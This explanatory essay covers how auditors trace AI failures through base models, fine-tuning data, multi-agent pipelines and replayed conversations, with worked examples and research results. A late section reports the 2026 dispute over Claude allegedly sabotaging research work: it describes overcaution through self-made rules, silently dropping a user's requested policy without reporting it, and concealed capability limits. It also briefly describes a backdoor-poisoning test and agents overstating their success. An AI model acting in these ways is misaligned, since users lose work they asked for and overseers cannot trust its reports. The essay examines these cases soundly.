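The second row is the most troublesome, because the base can influence behaviour that it never showed. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would later answer badly. The new behaviour appeared during fine-tuning, but which questions it affected depended partly on the base. A base may also fail to show a fault because it can't yet do the task. For example, the yellow-circle bias from ImageNet could affect CIFAR-10 answers only once the network had learned to give them.

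Model diffing is therefore similar to bisection, which finds the first version that fails but doesn't show whether the change in that version was a mistake. If the insurer's base model gets the amount right in Polish and the contractor's version doesn't, the auditor can say that the error appeared when the contractor fine-tuned this base on these letters. To say more, she needs new training runs. The contractor could fine-tune the same base on corrected letters, and a different base on the original letters. If the error disappears with the corrected letters but remains with the different base, the letters are the likely cause. If it disappears in both runs, the error depends on the combination of this base and these letters.

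## Measuring how much each training stage contributed

New training runs can show that an error occurs only when a particular base model is combined with particular fine-tuning data. The contractor and the base model's developer may then ask how much of the error each caused, for instance because they have to share the cost of fixing it. This question has a single answer only if an investigator can separate each part's effect from the others', as the fifth condition requires.

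### Four failure rates

Suppose the contractor trains four versions of the claims model. It uses either the suspect base or a sound one, and either the suspect letters or corrected ones. In this invented example, the versions give the wrong amount for the following shares of Polish test letters:

| | Corrected letters | Suspect letters |
|---|---|---|
| Sound base | 2% | 4% |
| Suspect base | 3% | 20% |

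Replacing only the suspect base with a sound one lowers the failure rate from 20% to 4%, a drop of 16 points. Replacing only the letters lowers it to 3%, a drop of 17 points. These drops add up to 33 points, but replacing both parts lowers the rate by only 18 points, to 2%. Attributing 16 points to the developer and 17 to the contractor therefore counts 15 points twice.

On its own, the suspect base adds 1 point, and the suspect letters on their own add 2. The other 15 points appear only when the two come together:

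interaction = 20 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 15

The size of an interaction depends partly on whether one expects effects to add or multiply. If they multiply, the base raises the rate by a factor of 1.5 and the letters by a factor of 2, so together they should give 6%, which leaves 14 points unexplained instead of 15. The choice hardly matters here, but it can create or remove a small interaction. Chance also affects the measured size. If the contractor tests each version on 1,000 different letters, the standard error of the interaction is about 1.6 points, which accounts for chance in the choice of test letters but not in training.

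In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. It considers every order in which the parts could arrive, notes how much each one adds on arrival, and takes the average:

| Order of arrival | Suspect base adds | Suspect letters add |
|---|---|---|
| Base first | 3 − 2 = 1 | 20 − 3 = 17 |
| Letters first | 20 − 4 = 16 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Average | 8.5 | 9.5 |

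The shares add up to 18, as they should. Each part gets the effect it has on its own plus half the interaction. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets a short list of fairness conditions, including that parts with equal contributions get equal shares.

Those conditions are a view about fairness, and nothing in the four failure rates makes half the correct fraction. Someone could argue for following the order in which the parts were actually added, which would give the base 1 point, because it came first, and the letters 17. Someone else could divide the interaction in proportion to the separate effects, which gives 6 and 12. All these splits fit the same data, and no further training run could favour one of them. An auditor can report that replacing either part would remove most of the failures, but she can't report 8.5 points as a finding. The parties can still adopt Shapley's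 rule in a contract.

### The model that would have existed

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a training stage by comparing the actual model with one that nobody trained:

effect of a stage = performance of the actual model − performance of the model without that stage's updates

Performance can be any number that depends on the model's output, such as the log probability the model assigns to a particular answer. A stage can be any set of training steps, from a single update to all of fine-tuning.

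Suppose pretraining moved the toy model's single weight from 0 to 5, and two fine-tuning steps then moved it to 4.25. Without fine-tuning the weight would be 5, so the effect of fine-tuning is 4.25 − 5 = −0.75. Without pretraining, the two fine-tuning steps would start from 0 and move the weight to 2 and then to 3, so the effect of pretraining is 4.25 − 3 = 1.25. Pretraining originally moved the weight by 5, but fine-tuning removed three quarters of that change.

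Deleting a training stage is a different experiment from replacing a suspect part with a sound one. A language model trained from random weights on claims correspondence alone could hardly write a sentence. By this definition, then, pretraining has an enormous effect on every answer the claims model gives, right or wrong, and an auditor learns nothing from that about the £5,000 error. She has to ask about something narrower, such as the effect of the training steps that used one collection of web pages.

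### Estimating the effect without retraining

Training a new model without the stage gives the answer directly, but it is expensive and has to be done again for each stage. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the effect from records of the original training. They call the result the Accountability Attribution Score, or AA-Score, and calculate it in four steps:

1. **Record the trajectory.** At each training step, the program saves the gradient, which gives the direction and strength with which the examples push each weight. It also saves the state of the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates.
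2. **Skip one update.** Right after the skipped step, the actual and the hypothetical weights differ by exactly the recorded update.
3. **Carry the difference forward.** Later steps would have started from different weights and so would have made different updates. In the simplest case, each later step changes the difference as follows: new difference ≈ (1 − learning rate × curvature) × old difference. Curvature is the amount by which the gradient changes when the weight changes. The full version uses a matrix that covers all the weights and also allows for momentum (the part of each update carried over from earlier ones) and weight decay (a steady pull towards zero).
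4. **Take a dot product.** Multiply each weight's final difference by the sensitivity of the performance measure to that weight, and add up the results.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the third step gives final differences of 0.2 and −0.1. If the log probability of "£5,000" rises by 3 per unit of the first weight and by 1 per unit of the second, the dot product is 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5. Since e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, the update made that answer about 1.65 times as likely. The final differences don't depend on the question, so the auditor can reuse them for any other answer.

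A stage's score is the sum of its steps' scores, but this sum can differ from the true effect of skipping the stage. In the toy model the learning rate is 0.5 and the curvature is 1, so each step halves any difference left by earlier steps. The effect of the first fine-tuning update, −0.5, shrinks to −0.25 by the end, and the second update is −0.25. The sum is −0.5, but the true effect of skipping both is −0.75. The two differ because each step's score is calculated with the other step still in place, and if only the first step were skipped, the second would make up for part of the loss.

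The gap can be much larger with more steps. If pretraining took ten such steps from 0 towards 5, its summed score would be about 0.01, compared with a true effect of about 1.25. Removing any one step changes little because the other nine nearly make up for it. Similarly, when two faults are each enough to cause a failure, an engineer who removes only one of them will still see the failure. Real networks don't settle as neatly as the toy model, so their scores may not be this far off.

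Zhang and colleagues also derive a limit on the error:

error ≤ ½ × *C* × *D*² × e^(2 × *η* × *Λ* × *n*)

*D* is the total size of the stage's updates, *η* is the highest learning rate, and *n* is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. *Λ* measures how quickly two nearby training runs can drift apart, and *C* collects several constants. If *η* × *Λ* is 0.001, the exponential factor is about 7 for a stage that began 1,000 steps before the end and about 485 million for one that began 10,000 steps before. A limit that large doesn't usefully constrain the error, though the actual error may still be small.

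The proof does not quite match the score, because it keeps the difference unchanged across the stage's own steps, while the summed score shrinks it at each step. Keeping it unchanged would give the correct −0.75 in the toy model. The formula is therefore more useful as a guide to what makes the estimate worse than as a guarantee for the score.

### How well the scores match retraining

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues trained models in three stages, left out one stage at a time, and retrained. They then calculated the correlation, across test examples, between the estimated effect of the stage and the real one:

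| Task | What the three stages used | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Upright digits, then digits turned by 45° and by 90° | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CelebA (is this person blonde?) | Three sets of photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments (is this comment toxic?) | Comments about religion, race and gender | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays (is the heart enlarged?) | Images from the US, Spain and Vietnam | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

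On MNIST, they also inserted a single picture of a 4 into training data that had none, and separately mislabeled five batches of pictures. The average correlation over the five MNIST tests was 0.946. An older method for individual training examples, which they adapted to whole stages, did almost as well on MNIST but usually did worse on the other tasks.

The scores can also guide a repair. In the CelebA dataset, hair colour is correlated with gender, so a model may learn to use one to predict the other. Zhang and colleagues divided a training run into ten stages and scored each for how much it taught the model about gender. When they retrained without the two highest-scoring stages, the log-likelihood of the gender label fell by 0.113. Retraining without the lowest-scoring stage raised it by 0.086.

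These high correlations suggest that the method can tell which test examples a stage affected most, but they are not evidence that it could assign 40% of an error to one stage and 60% to another. Correlation ignores scale, so if every score were a third too small, as in the toy model's fine-tuning stage, the correlation would still be perfect.

The experiments also provide little evidence about base models. Google's Gemma 3, the language model used for CivilComments, and the image networks used for CelebA and the X-rays had all finished pretraining before the first of the three stages began. In the X-ray test, the researchers trained only the network's last layer, which is a much simpler problem. The largest model in their separate speed tests had 410 million weights, and they say it remains open whether the method works for large models.

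According to the error formula, later stages should be easier to judge because less training follows them. The CelebA results fit this, but on the X-rays the last stage has the lowest correlation, so other factors also matter. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a related method. In small image networks, the error grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the example. Near the end of training, the estimated ranking of examples was almost perfect.

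### Scattered poison and missing records

Zhang and colleagues also tested a deliberate attack, adding altered pictures to an image collection so that a network would give a chosen answer whenever a picture contained a certain pattern. The AA-Score clearly identified the bad batches when each batch held only altered or only normal pictures. Because each score covers a whole batch, that clear separation disappeared when every batch held some of both. They recommend methods that score individual examples for such cases.

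The insurer's case looks more like the second experiment. A contractor would normally shuffle the old correspondence before training, which would spread the Polish letters over most of the batches. An AA-Score could show that fine-tuning made the £5,000 answer more likely, but it might not identify the letters responsible.

The base model's contribution is harder for the auditor to estimate. Its early training comes first, so errors in the estimate have the most time to build up. The method also needs the recorded training trajectory, which outsiders seldom have. For a model with 7 billion weights, saving one gradient and one momentum value per weight, at two bytes each, would take 28 gigabytes per step, or 2.8 petabytes over 100,000 steps. Even the developer may have kept only occasional checkpoints, and Zhang and colleagues suggest reconstructing the trajectory from these at some loss of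 accuracy. The contractor can much more easily keep records of its own short fine-tuning run, especially if it trains only a small adapter.

### From stages to single examples

Data attribution asks the same question about individual training examples. An influence function, the best-known method, estimates how an answer would change if the developer removed one example and trained again:

influence = (gradient of the answer's loss) × (inverse of the curvature) × (gradient of the example's loss)

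The loss is the mismatch that training tries to reduce. To see how the approximation works, suppose training sets a model's single weight to the average of three targets, 4, 4 and 7, which is 5. The third example's gradient is 5 − 7 = −2, the curvature is 1, and the example makes up a third of the data, so the estimated change in the weight from removing it is −2/3, or about −0.67. The true change is −1, because the weight would fall from 5 to 4. The formula uses the slope at the current weight, so it works well when the removed example is one of thousands but poorly when it is one of three.

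The method has other problems when applied to language models. The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss, but developers rarely train for that long. The method can also miss the combined effect of a group of training examples. If 500 Polish letters all give £5,000 as the limit, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even though removing all 500 might correct the error.

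To judge the base model's contribution, the auditor would have to trace the fine-tuned model's answer back to the pretraining data. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (2020) extended influence functions to models trained in more than one stage. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapted this to models in which fine-tuning can change all the weights, and applied it to one with 3 billion weights. Its formula assumes that fine-tuning leaves the weights close to those of the base model, so the estimate is less reliable after heavy fine-tuning, which may be what the auditor is investigating. To save computation, the method scores only the pretraining texts that resemble the question, so it would miss an influential text on another subject.

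### How accurate data attribution has become

Until recently, influence estimates for neural networks often failed to predict what happened after real retraining. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate the influence exactly by working backwards through every step of the training run, much as ordinary training works backwards through the layers of a network. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2B with an adapter, then repeated the training without a random 1% of the examples. Across many such removals, the predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.97, while two established methods did no better than guessing.

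Older methods predict the average result over training runs that differ only in their random choices. MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom, fixes those choices and estimates how one particular model would have turned out if its training data had been different, which is what an auditor wants to know about a product that has already failed.

The exact calculation takes three to five times as long as training, and it has to be repeated for each answer. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation by measuring combinations of answers, and tested this on a language model with 92 million weights. MAGIC's predictions get worse as the share of removed data rises towards 20%. The method also needs training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data. When it doesn't, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest treating the model after the first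 few hundred steps as the starting point, which leaves the effect of the earliest data unmeasured.

Deng and colleagues looked for the cause of errors in cheaper methods. They found that the methods assumed a simple optimiser, while developers train most language models with a more complicated one called AdamW. (The AA-Score, too, assumes simple updates with momentum.) Correcting this raised the correlation in every test, but how high it rose depended on the learning rate:

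| Method | Model | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, as tested by Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B with an adapter | 0.97 |
| Corrected method of Deng and colleagues | GPT-2 | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Corrected method of Deng and colleagues | Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights | 0.28 to 0.67 |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the other two because Deng and colleagues removed a single example from a single training step, and the effect of such a small change is harder to predict. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the corrected method directly with MAGIC on GPT-2 and measured 0.845 for the corrected method and 0.833 for MAGIC, which took longer.

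Liu and colleagues also ran several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion weights, which shows that the computation is possible at that size. Whether the answers are right at that size remains unclear, because the largest model they checked against retraining had 7 billion weights. The training data for that check was 512 short passages, a tiny fraction of the size of a pretraining collection. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) applied influence functions to models with 7 and 35 billion weights, but scored only a sample of 5 million documents because the full collection was too large. Such a sample could easily miss the few pages from which a base model learned an error.

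### Whether the top-ranked examples are the right ones

Besides testing how well a method predicts the effect of random removals, an auditor needs to know whether the examples it ranks as most influential taught the model the behaviour in question. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* by training pairs of small language models. One model learned from a whole collection of text, and the other from the same collection without any sentence that showed a certain feature, such as the use of "himself" in "The boy hurt himself". If only the first model could handle the feature, it must have learned it from the removed sentences. The researchers then checked how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential were among those removed.

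The best results were 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars", but only 30% for words like "himself". For facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of, the figure was at most 35%. Many of the other sentences were still loosely relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" also links "boy" with a masculine word. A plain keyword search found the right sentences for "himself" every time. So an auditor who suspects the Polish letters may want to search the data for "£5,000" before calculating anything.

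Some of the rankings worked only when the researchers compared a correct sentence with an incorrect one and looked for examples that favoured the correct one. The auditor can do the same because she has both the right amount and the wrong one. Many other cases, such as a badly written summary, have no single correct version to compare with.

The facts also show that effects in the data can be hard to separate. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one, accuracy on facts that the text had covered fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points. The filter may have missed some sentences, but the models probably also learned from indirect evidence. Some removals even helped with other facts. A model could correctly choose Prague as the Czech capital without the sentences about Warsaw, because Warsaw no longer competed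 with it. The models were small and each was trained only once, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones. The researchers warn that influence functions could lead to "unwarranted blame".

Different methods can also rank the same data differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. For example, a contractor might present whichever ranking puts the base model's pretraining data first. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually changing the data.

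An attribution score is therefore most useful as a lead to investigate. If the Polish letters rank highest, the contractor can check the result by fine-tuning again on corrected letters, which takes little enough compute to repeat. If web pages from pretraining rank highest, only the base model's developer could run the same check, and a full check would mean pretraining the model again.

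## Finding the failing component in a running AI system

The claims assistant sends a letter and some policy pages to one model. Many newer products divide such a job among several models, search tools and sets of instructions, which pass messages to one another. Fine-tuning blends contributions inside the weights, but messages between parts show where one part's work ends and the next part's begins. An auditor can read a message, store it, replace it with a corrected one and run the rest of the system from there, much as an engineer tests software with a stub.

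### When a repair makes the whole worse

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) tested how repairing each component would affect a system that writes captions for photographs. A detector listed words for what the picture seemed to show, a language model built candidate sentences from them, and a ranker chose one sentence. The researchers had no better detector to install, so they paid people online to correct the detector's list of words, and did the same for the outputs of the other two components. They then compared the captions with and without these simulated repairs, and found that some repairs made the captions worse.

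In an invented example, a photograph shows a woman with a ukulele, and the detector lists "woman" and "guitar". The caption "a woman playing a guitar" is nearly right. Someone then corrects "guitar" to "ukulele", a word that was rare in the language model's training data, and the caption becomes "a woman cutting a ukulele". The detector's mistake had hidden a weakness in the language model.

Suppose people accept the following shares of captions:

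| | Language model as it is | Language model repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Detector as it is | 60% | 63% |
| Detector repaired | 55% | 80% |

Repairing the detector lowers the score by 5 points if the language model is left as it is, but raises it by 17 points if the language model has already been repaired. An engineer who tested repairing only the detector would conclude that it was not the problem. Under Shapley's rule, the detector's contribution is the average of the two effects, 6 points, which matches neither situation. The table can still guide repairs. If there is money for only one, the engineer should improve the language model, even though the detector made the mistake in this picture.

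### A required relation for every part

Correcting outputs by hand is slow and requires knowing the right output at every stage. In SETA, Chowdhury and D'Souza instead use metamorphic relations to check each component's outputs for consistency with one another. Their main example is a camera system for railway maintenance vehicles. A detector finds objects such as signals and signs and passes some of them to five smaller classifiers, one of which reads speed limits.

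SETA runs the system on a picture and again on a copy with added fog, snow, blur or noise, and compares each part's two outputs. The detector must not find anything in the altered picture that it did not find in the original. The objects it still finds must keep their labels and almost exactly the same positions. A classifier must give the same label both times. If any part breaks its relation, SETA counts the run as a system failure. It then calculates:

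failure contribution = failed runs in which the part deviated / all failed runs

Suppose 100 runs fail, and the detector deviates in 80 of them, the speed classifier in 40 and a signal classifier in 40. Their contributions are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. Dividing each by the sum, 1.6, gives attribution scores of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

Like the Ochiai formula, this score measures association, and Chowdhury and D'Souza call it correlational. It contains less information than Ochiai's because any deviation makes the run a failure. No part can deviate in a successful run, so the score depends only on how often each part deviates. It doesn't show whether the deviation changed what the vehicle did. The method records the order in which the parts ran, but the score doesn't use it. Chowdhury and D'Souza don't simply blame the first part that breaks its relation, because an earlier part may have made an error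 that its own relation doesn't cover.

The detector's relation has such a gap when fog hides a speed sign completely. The remaining objects were all in the original picture, so the detector passes, but the speed classifier receives no input from the foggy picture. The published algorithm adds a count against a part that ran on only one of the two pictures, so if another part deviates in the same run, the algorithm counts the detector's omission against the classifier.

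In the railway test, the detector had the highest score for all ten kinds of distortion reported. In fog, for example, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the speed classifier and 0.10 for the signal classifier. The other three classifiers never ran. The scores for each distortion should add up to 1, but the printed scores add up to anywhere from about 0.10 to 1.05, so they can't be the shares the formula defines. The ranking may still be right, but the test had no known faults to check it against.

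In a second test, SETA estimated the accuracy of three image classifiers from consistency alone, and each estimate was within two percentage points of the accuracy measured against known answers. SETA rated a small custom network as the weakest, with an estimated accuracy of 81.3%, but VGG16 was slightly less accurate (79.8%, compared with 80.0% for the custom network). This is good evidence that consistency can be used to estimate accuracy when no correct answers are available. The test provides little evidence about tracing a fault through a chain, because the three classifiers worked independently.

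### The decisive error in a transcript

AI agents, models that choose their own next actions, usually exchange messages in ordinary language. An auditor can therefore read what happened step by step. Suppose the insurer rebuilds its assistant as four agents, and a customer with the add-on receives the wrong amount:

| Step | Agent | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reader | Summarised the letter but misspelled the customer's street |
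| 2 | Searcher | Returned the policy pages without the one about the add-on |
| 3 | Assessor | Concluded that the cover was £5,000 |
| 4 | Writer | Quoted £5,000 to the customer |

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which defines an error as decisive if correcting it would have made the task succeed. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. Correcting the street name in step 1 would not have changed the amount, so that error is not decisive. Correcting step 2, 3 or 4 would have changed it, so under this definition the decisive error is the searcher's at step 2.

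This rule makes scoring easy by giving one answer per transcript, but it settles some matters by convention. If the assessor had instructions to check for add-ons, it failed too, and the rule doesn't record that. If two errors were each enough to produce the wrong amount, no single step would be decisive. Because a transcript records only what happened, the label also depends on a person's judgement of what would have happened after a correction.

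In 2025, the best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted newer models with transcripts from the same benchmark. The short transcripts have 9 steps on average and the long ones 29:

| Model | Short: right agent | Short: right step | Long: right agent | Long: right step |
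|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 30% | 13% | 46% | 0% |

The best models name the wrong step in most long transcripts, though they do much better than guessing, which would find the right step in a 29-step transcript about 3% of the time. The agent scores are higher partly because naming the right agent counts as correct even when the step is wrong, and one agent may take many of the steps. All the long-transcript percentages are consistent with a test set of 28 cases, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on steps amounts to one transcript. Stronger models have since come out, including Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November.

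Other researchers have tried to improve on plain prompting. Zheng and colleagues describe methods that narrow the search to a stretch of the transcript before choosing a step, and one called DoVer that tests a suspected step by intervening in the run. They also cite TraceElephant, a benchmark in which attribution was substantially more accurate with complete execution records than with partial ones. Better logs may therefore help an auditor as much as a better method of reading them.

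### Information that a model holds but does not state

Zheng and colleagues also investigated whether the models fail because they lack the information or because they do not use it. They fed the transcripts to seven small open models, with up to 7 billion weights, and recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the end of each step. They trained a probe, a weighted sum of these numbers, to distinguish failing steps from other steps. On new transcripts, they took the step with the highest sum as the probe's answer.

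| Share of failing steps found by the seven models | Short transcripts | Long transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt for each model | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |

Grafting feeds some of this information back into the answer through attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how much each earlier word influences the current calculation. Some heads concentrate on the failing step, while others have a large effect on the answer. Grafting identifies both kinds on training transcripts. On a new transcript, it uses the first group to select a step, then alters the second group's output to favour that step.

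Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode the answer but don't output it. The probe results don't fully support this, because the probe was trained on transcripts with labelled failing steps and the prompted models were not. The probe may have learned regularities in the benchmark, such as where failures usually occur or how a failing agent tends to write. A probe trained on simple text features, without activations, would show how much of the gain comes from such regularities. Grafting is better evidence because it uses the model's existing attention patterns, although the researchers needed labels to choose the attention heads.

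For now, an auditor would do better to prompt a large model than to probe a small one. GPT-5.6 Terra and Opus 5, when prompted, found more failing steps than any probe of a small model did. The experiments did not include probes of large models, whose activations are usually available only to their developers.

### Replaying a failed conversation

A replay can test an explanation that a transcript only suggests. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan, investigates failures of its customer-service agent. Keeta wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with its own model of 31 billion weights and keep training that model on its mistakes, so it had to know which failures the model had caused. Training the model on failures caused by a broken tool would teach it to work around the tool.

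For each confirmed failure, an outside AI model collects the conversation, the tools' replies, the instructions the agent had at the time and any recent changes to those instructions. Where feasible, it then replays the case, changing the model, the instructions and the tools separately. Jiang and colleagues warn that a recent change to the instructions does not by itself show that they caused the failure. If the replays do not isolate a cause, the case stays labelled "multi-cause" or "unknown".

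Suppose the insurer replays a failed claim 100 times under each of four conditions. The counts below are invented, and each column is a different claim:

| What the insurer changes | Claim A: wrong amounts | Claim B: wrong amounts | Claim C: wrong amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Model | 38 | 39 | 41 |
| Instructions | 3 | 18 | 37 |
| Tools | 41 | 16 | 39 |
| **Label** | Instructions | Multi-cause | Unknown |

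In claim C, no single exchange helps. Two parts might each be enough to cause the error, or the cause might lie in something the insurer did not vary. If the insurer chose the part with the lowest number, it would be blaming the instructions on the basis of a difference of three, which chance could easily produce.

A recording may also lack a reply that the replacement agent needs. If the original agent searched for "water damage" and the replacement searches for "burst pipe", the recording has no reply to the new search. The insurer must then run the real tool, which may have changed, or simulate it. CARE partly avoids this problem when it prepares training examples. It cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision and determines only what the agent should have done there, with the information it had. Later messages don't help with this because they depend on the mistake.

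The same rule prevents blaming the model for a tool's error. If the first defect is in a tool, Keeta sends the case for tool repair, even if the model made mistakes afterwards. A decision counts as wrong only if it was wrong under the policy in force when the agent made it. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues included the same condition in their perfect test.

Over five rounds of training, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. The process as a whole evidently improved the model, but that doesn't establish that each attribution was right, since training could succeed even if some examples belonged to another category. Engineers could test the attributions directly by planting failures in known components.

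### Ruling out the evaluator and the environment

Two of CARE's five categories cover problems outside the agent. If a judge's verdict lacks support, Keeta discards the verdict and recalibrates the judge. If a timeout or a missing file ruined the run, the case gets no quality label. The judge's input leaves out which model version produced a conversation and whether another system had already marked it as bad, because the judge might rely on that information instead of examining the conversation.

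These checks should come before any search for a faulty component. Suppose 5% of 1,000 replies are wrong, and an AI judge flags 90% of the wrong replies and 5% of the correct ones. The judge would flag 45 wrong replies and about 48 correct ones. An auditor who accepted all the flags would spend more than half her effort looking for the causes of failures that never happened.

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners and concluded that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system. Jarmak describes two ways a check can go wrong. The checking program may not run properly, or may run on the wrong version of the work. It may also run properly but be unable to tell good work from bad. An agent's own report is a particularly poor check. In one set of experiments Jarmak describes, a model submitted work in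 every trial but had solved only 44% of the tasks according to an outside test.

For the claims assistant, the auditor can give the judge some replies she knows are right and others she knows are wrong. She can then rerun the failed letters on a machine she knows works. Both checks take much less work than fine-tuning a model again.

### The dispute over Claude and sabotaged code

In late November 2026, users accused Anthropic's Claude models of deliberately spoiling their work. Pietro Schirano, a former Anthropic contractor, wrote that Claude would "sabotage the work at every stage" of machine-learning research. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Schirano built an add-on that sends such work to competing models. Jake Kozloski, the founder of the dating service Keeper, said that Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' stated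 skin-tone preferences and sabotaged a model for estimating IQ.

Anthropic's spokesperson, Edwin Wee Arbus, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He said some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude too rigidly follows rules it makes for itself during long tasks. Users can ask it to review and remove those rules. Arbus also said that Anthropic does not degrade answers about AI research when it serves the model. But during training, it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills, such as work on kernels, to about the level of Opus 5.5.

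Users had a reason to suspect hidden limits. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, its system card, a document about the model's behaviour and safety, described measures that would make Claude less effective at developing frontier language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the passage. Claude did not tell users when these limits applied. They could work by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's activations or adding a small set of trained weights.

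Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). After protests, the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limits visible. Its revised system card describes a switch to an Opus model for such requests, so the restriction remains but is no longer concealed.

The evidence for deliberate sabotage in November is weak. Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026) reports that Xinya Du tested the accusation and, after correcting the experiment, found a gap of only 7% that was not statistically significant. A real gap is still possible. If the true success rates were 80% and 73%, a test would need about 570 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

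Claude's admission of a mistake is weak evidence that it caused the fault, because a model can produce a plausible confession when accused, whatever the actual cause. The same caution applies to the findings of a second AI agent that a user has asked to look for sabotage, because the user has told it what to find.

A replayable trace would be more useful. It would need to contain the model's version, every message and tool reply, the harness's instructions and any notes that Claude wrote for itself. The harness matters because three changes to Claude Code had made the model seem worse earlier that year. With such a trace, an investigator could test the explanations separately:

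| Possible explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer was wrong | Run the code and compare it with the written request | The code does what the user asked |
| An ordinary mistake | Repeat the step many times, for AI research and for similar work on other subjects | The error is about equally common in both |
| A rule that Claude wrote for itself | Delete the rule from its notes and continue from that point | The unwanted change becomes much rarer |
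| A skill limited in training | Describe the same kernel task as part of a weather model | The work stays equally poor |
| A response to the subject of AI research | Describe the same kernel task as part of a weather model | The work improves |

A trace on the user's side would miss changes to activations or weights on Anthropic's servers, because those changes leave no message for the user to record. If the work improved under the weather description, the cause could be a hidden limit in the service or something the model had learned in training. Telling these two causes apart would require Anthropic's serving records or a run of the same weights without any additional measures.

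Kozloski's case comes closest to a usable record because he published timestamped steps. If his account is accurate, Claude seemed to agree to add the policy he wanted, then removed it without reporting the removal. Attachment to a rule Claude had made itself could explain why it removed the policy, but not why it failed to report doing so. An investigator could test whether the rule caused the removal by deleting Claude's rule and replaying the task. To investigate the failure to report, they could compare how often Claude reports changes prompted by its own rules with how often it reports other changes.

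The silent removal is a failure whether or not anyone intended it. Whatever one thinks of the policy, an agent should either carry out an instruction or say that it has not. A replay of Kozloski's session cannot show whether Anthropic meant to produce such behaviour, because it does not contain Anthropic's training data or objectives.

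## What an audit can conclude and who must repair the fault

An audit can find the cause of a failure without establishing who can repair it or who must answer for it. Suppose a travel agency sold a booking assistant built on Claude Haiku 3.5 in August 2025, when a compiler defect sometimes made the model drop its most probable token. The fault was in the compiler, but Anthropic could stop the failures by changing its own code. A customer who got a ticket for the wrong day would have complained to the travel agency, which controlled neither the compiler nor the model.

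Experiments can establish the cause of a fault. Who can repair it depends on who controls the code, weights or data, and who must answer for it depends on contracts and law. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes accountability as a relationship in which someone explains their conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, that can impose consequences. It warns that holding the wrong party to account can defeat the purpose of accountability.

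### What each level of access permits

An auditor's conclusions are limited by the tests she can run, and those depend on what the suppliers let her see.

| Access | Tests it permits | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Measure the failure rate, compare groups of customers, compare answers over time | The system fails at a certain rate for certain inputs, or its behaviour has changed |
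| A pinned model, which the supplier undertakes not to change | Vary the prompt, the retrieved pages and the settings, one at a time | The failure comes from the harness, or it remains when the harness is correct |
| Weights of the base and fine-tuned models | Run both on her own machine and compare them | The host is not needed for the failure, and the failure was or wasn't visible before fine-tuning |
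| Training records, with the means to retrain | Exchange the data or the base model and train again | The data, the base model or the combination causes the failure |

Pinning keeps the weights constant, but the serving software may still change. The auditor should therefore send the same reference letters before and after each experiment to check that the service has not changed.

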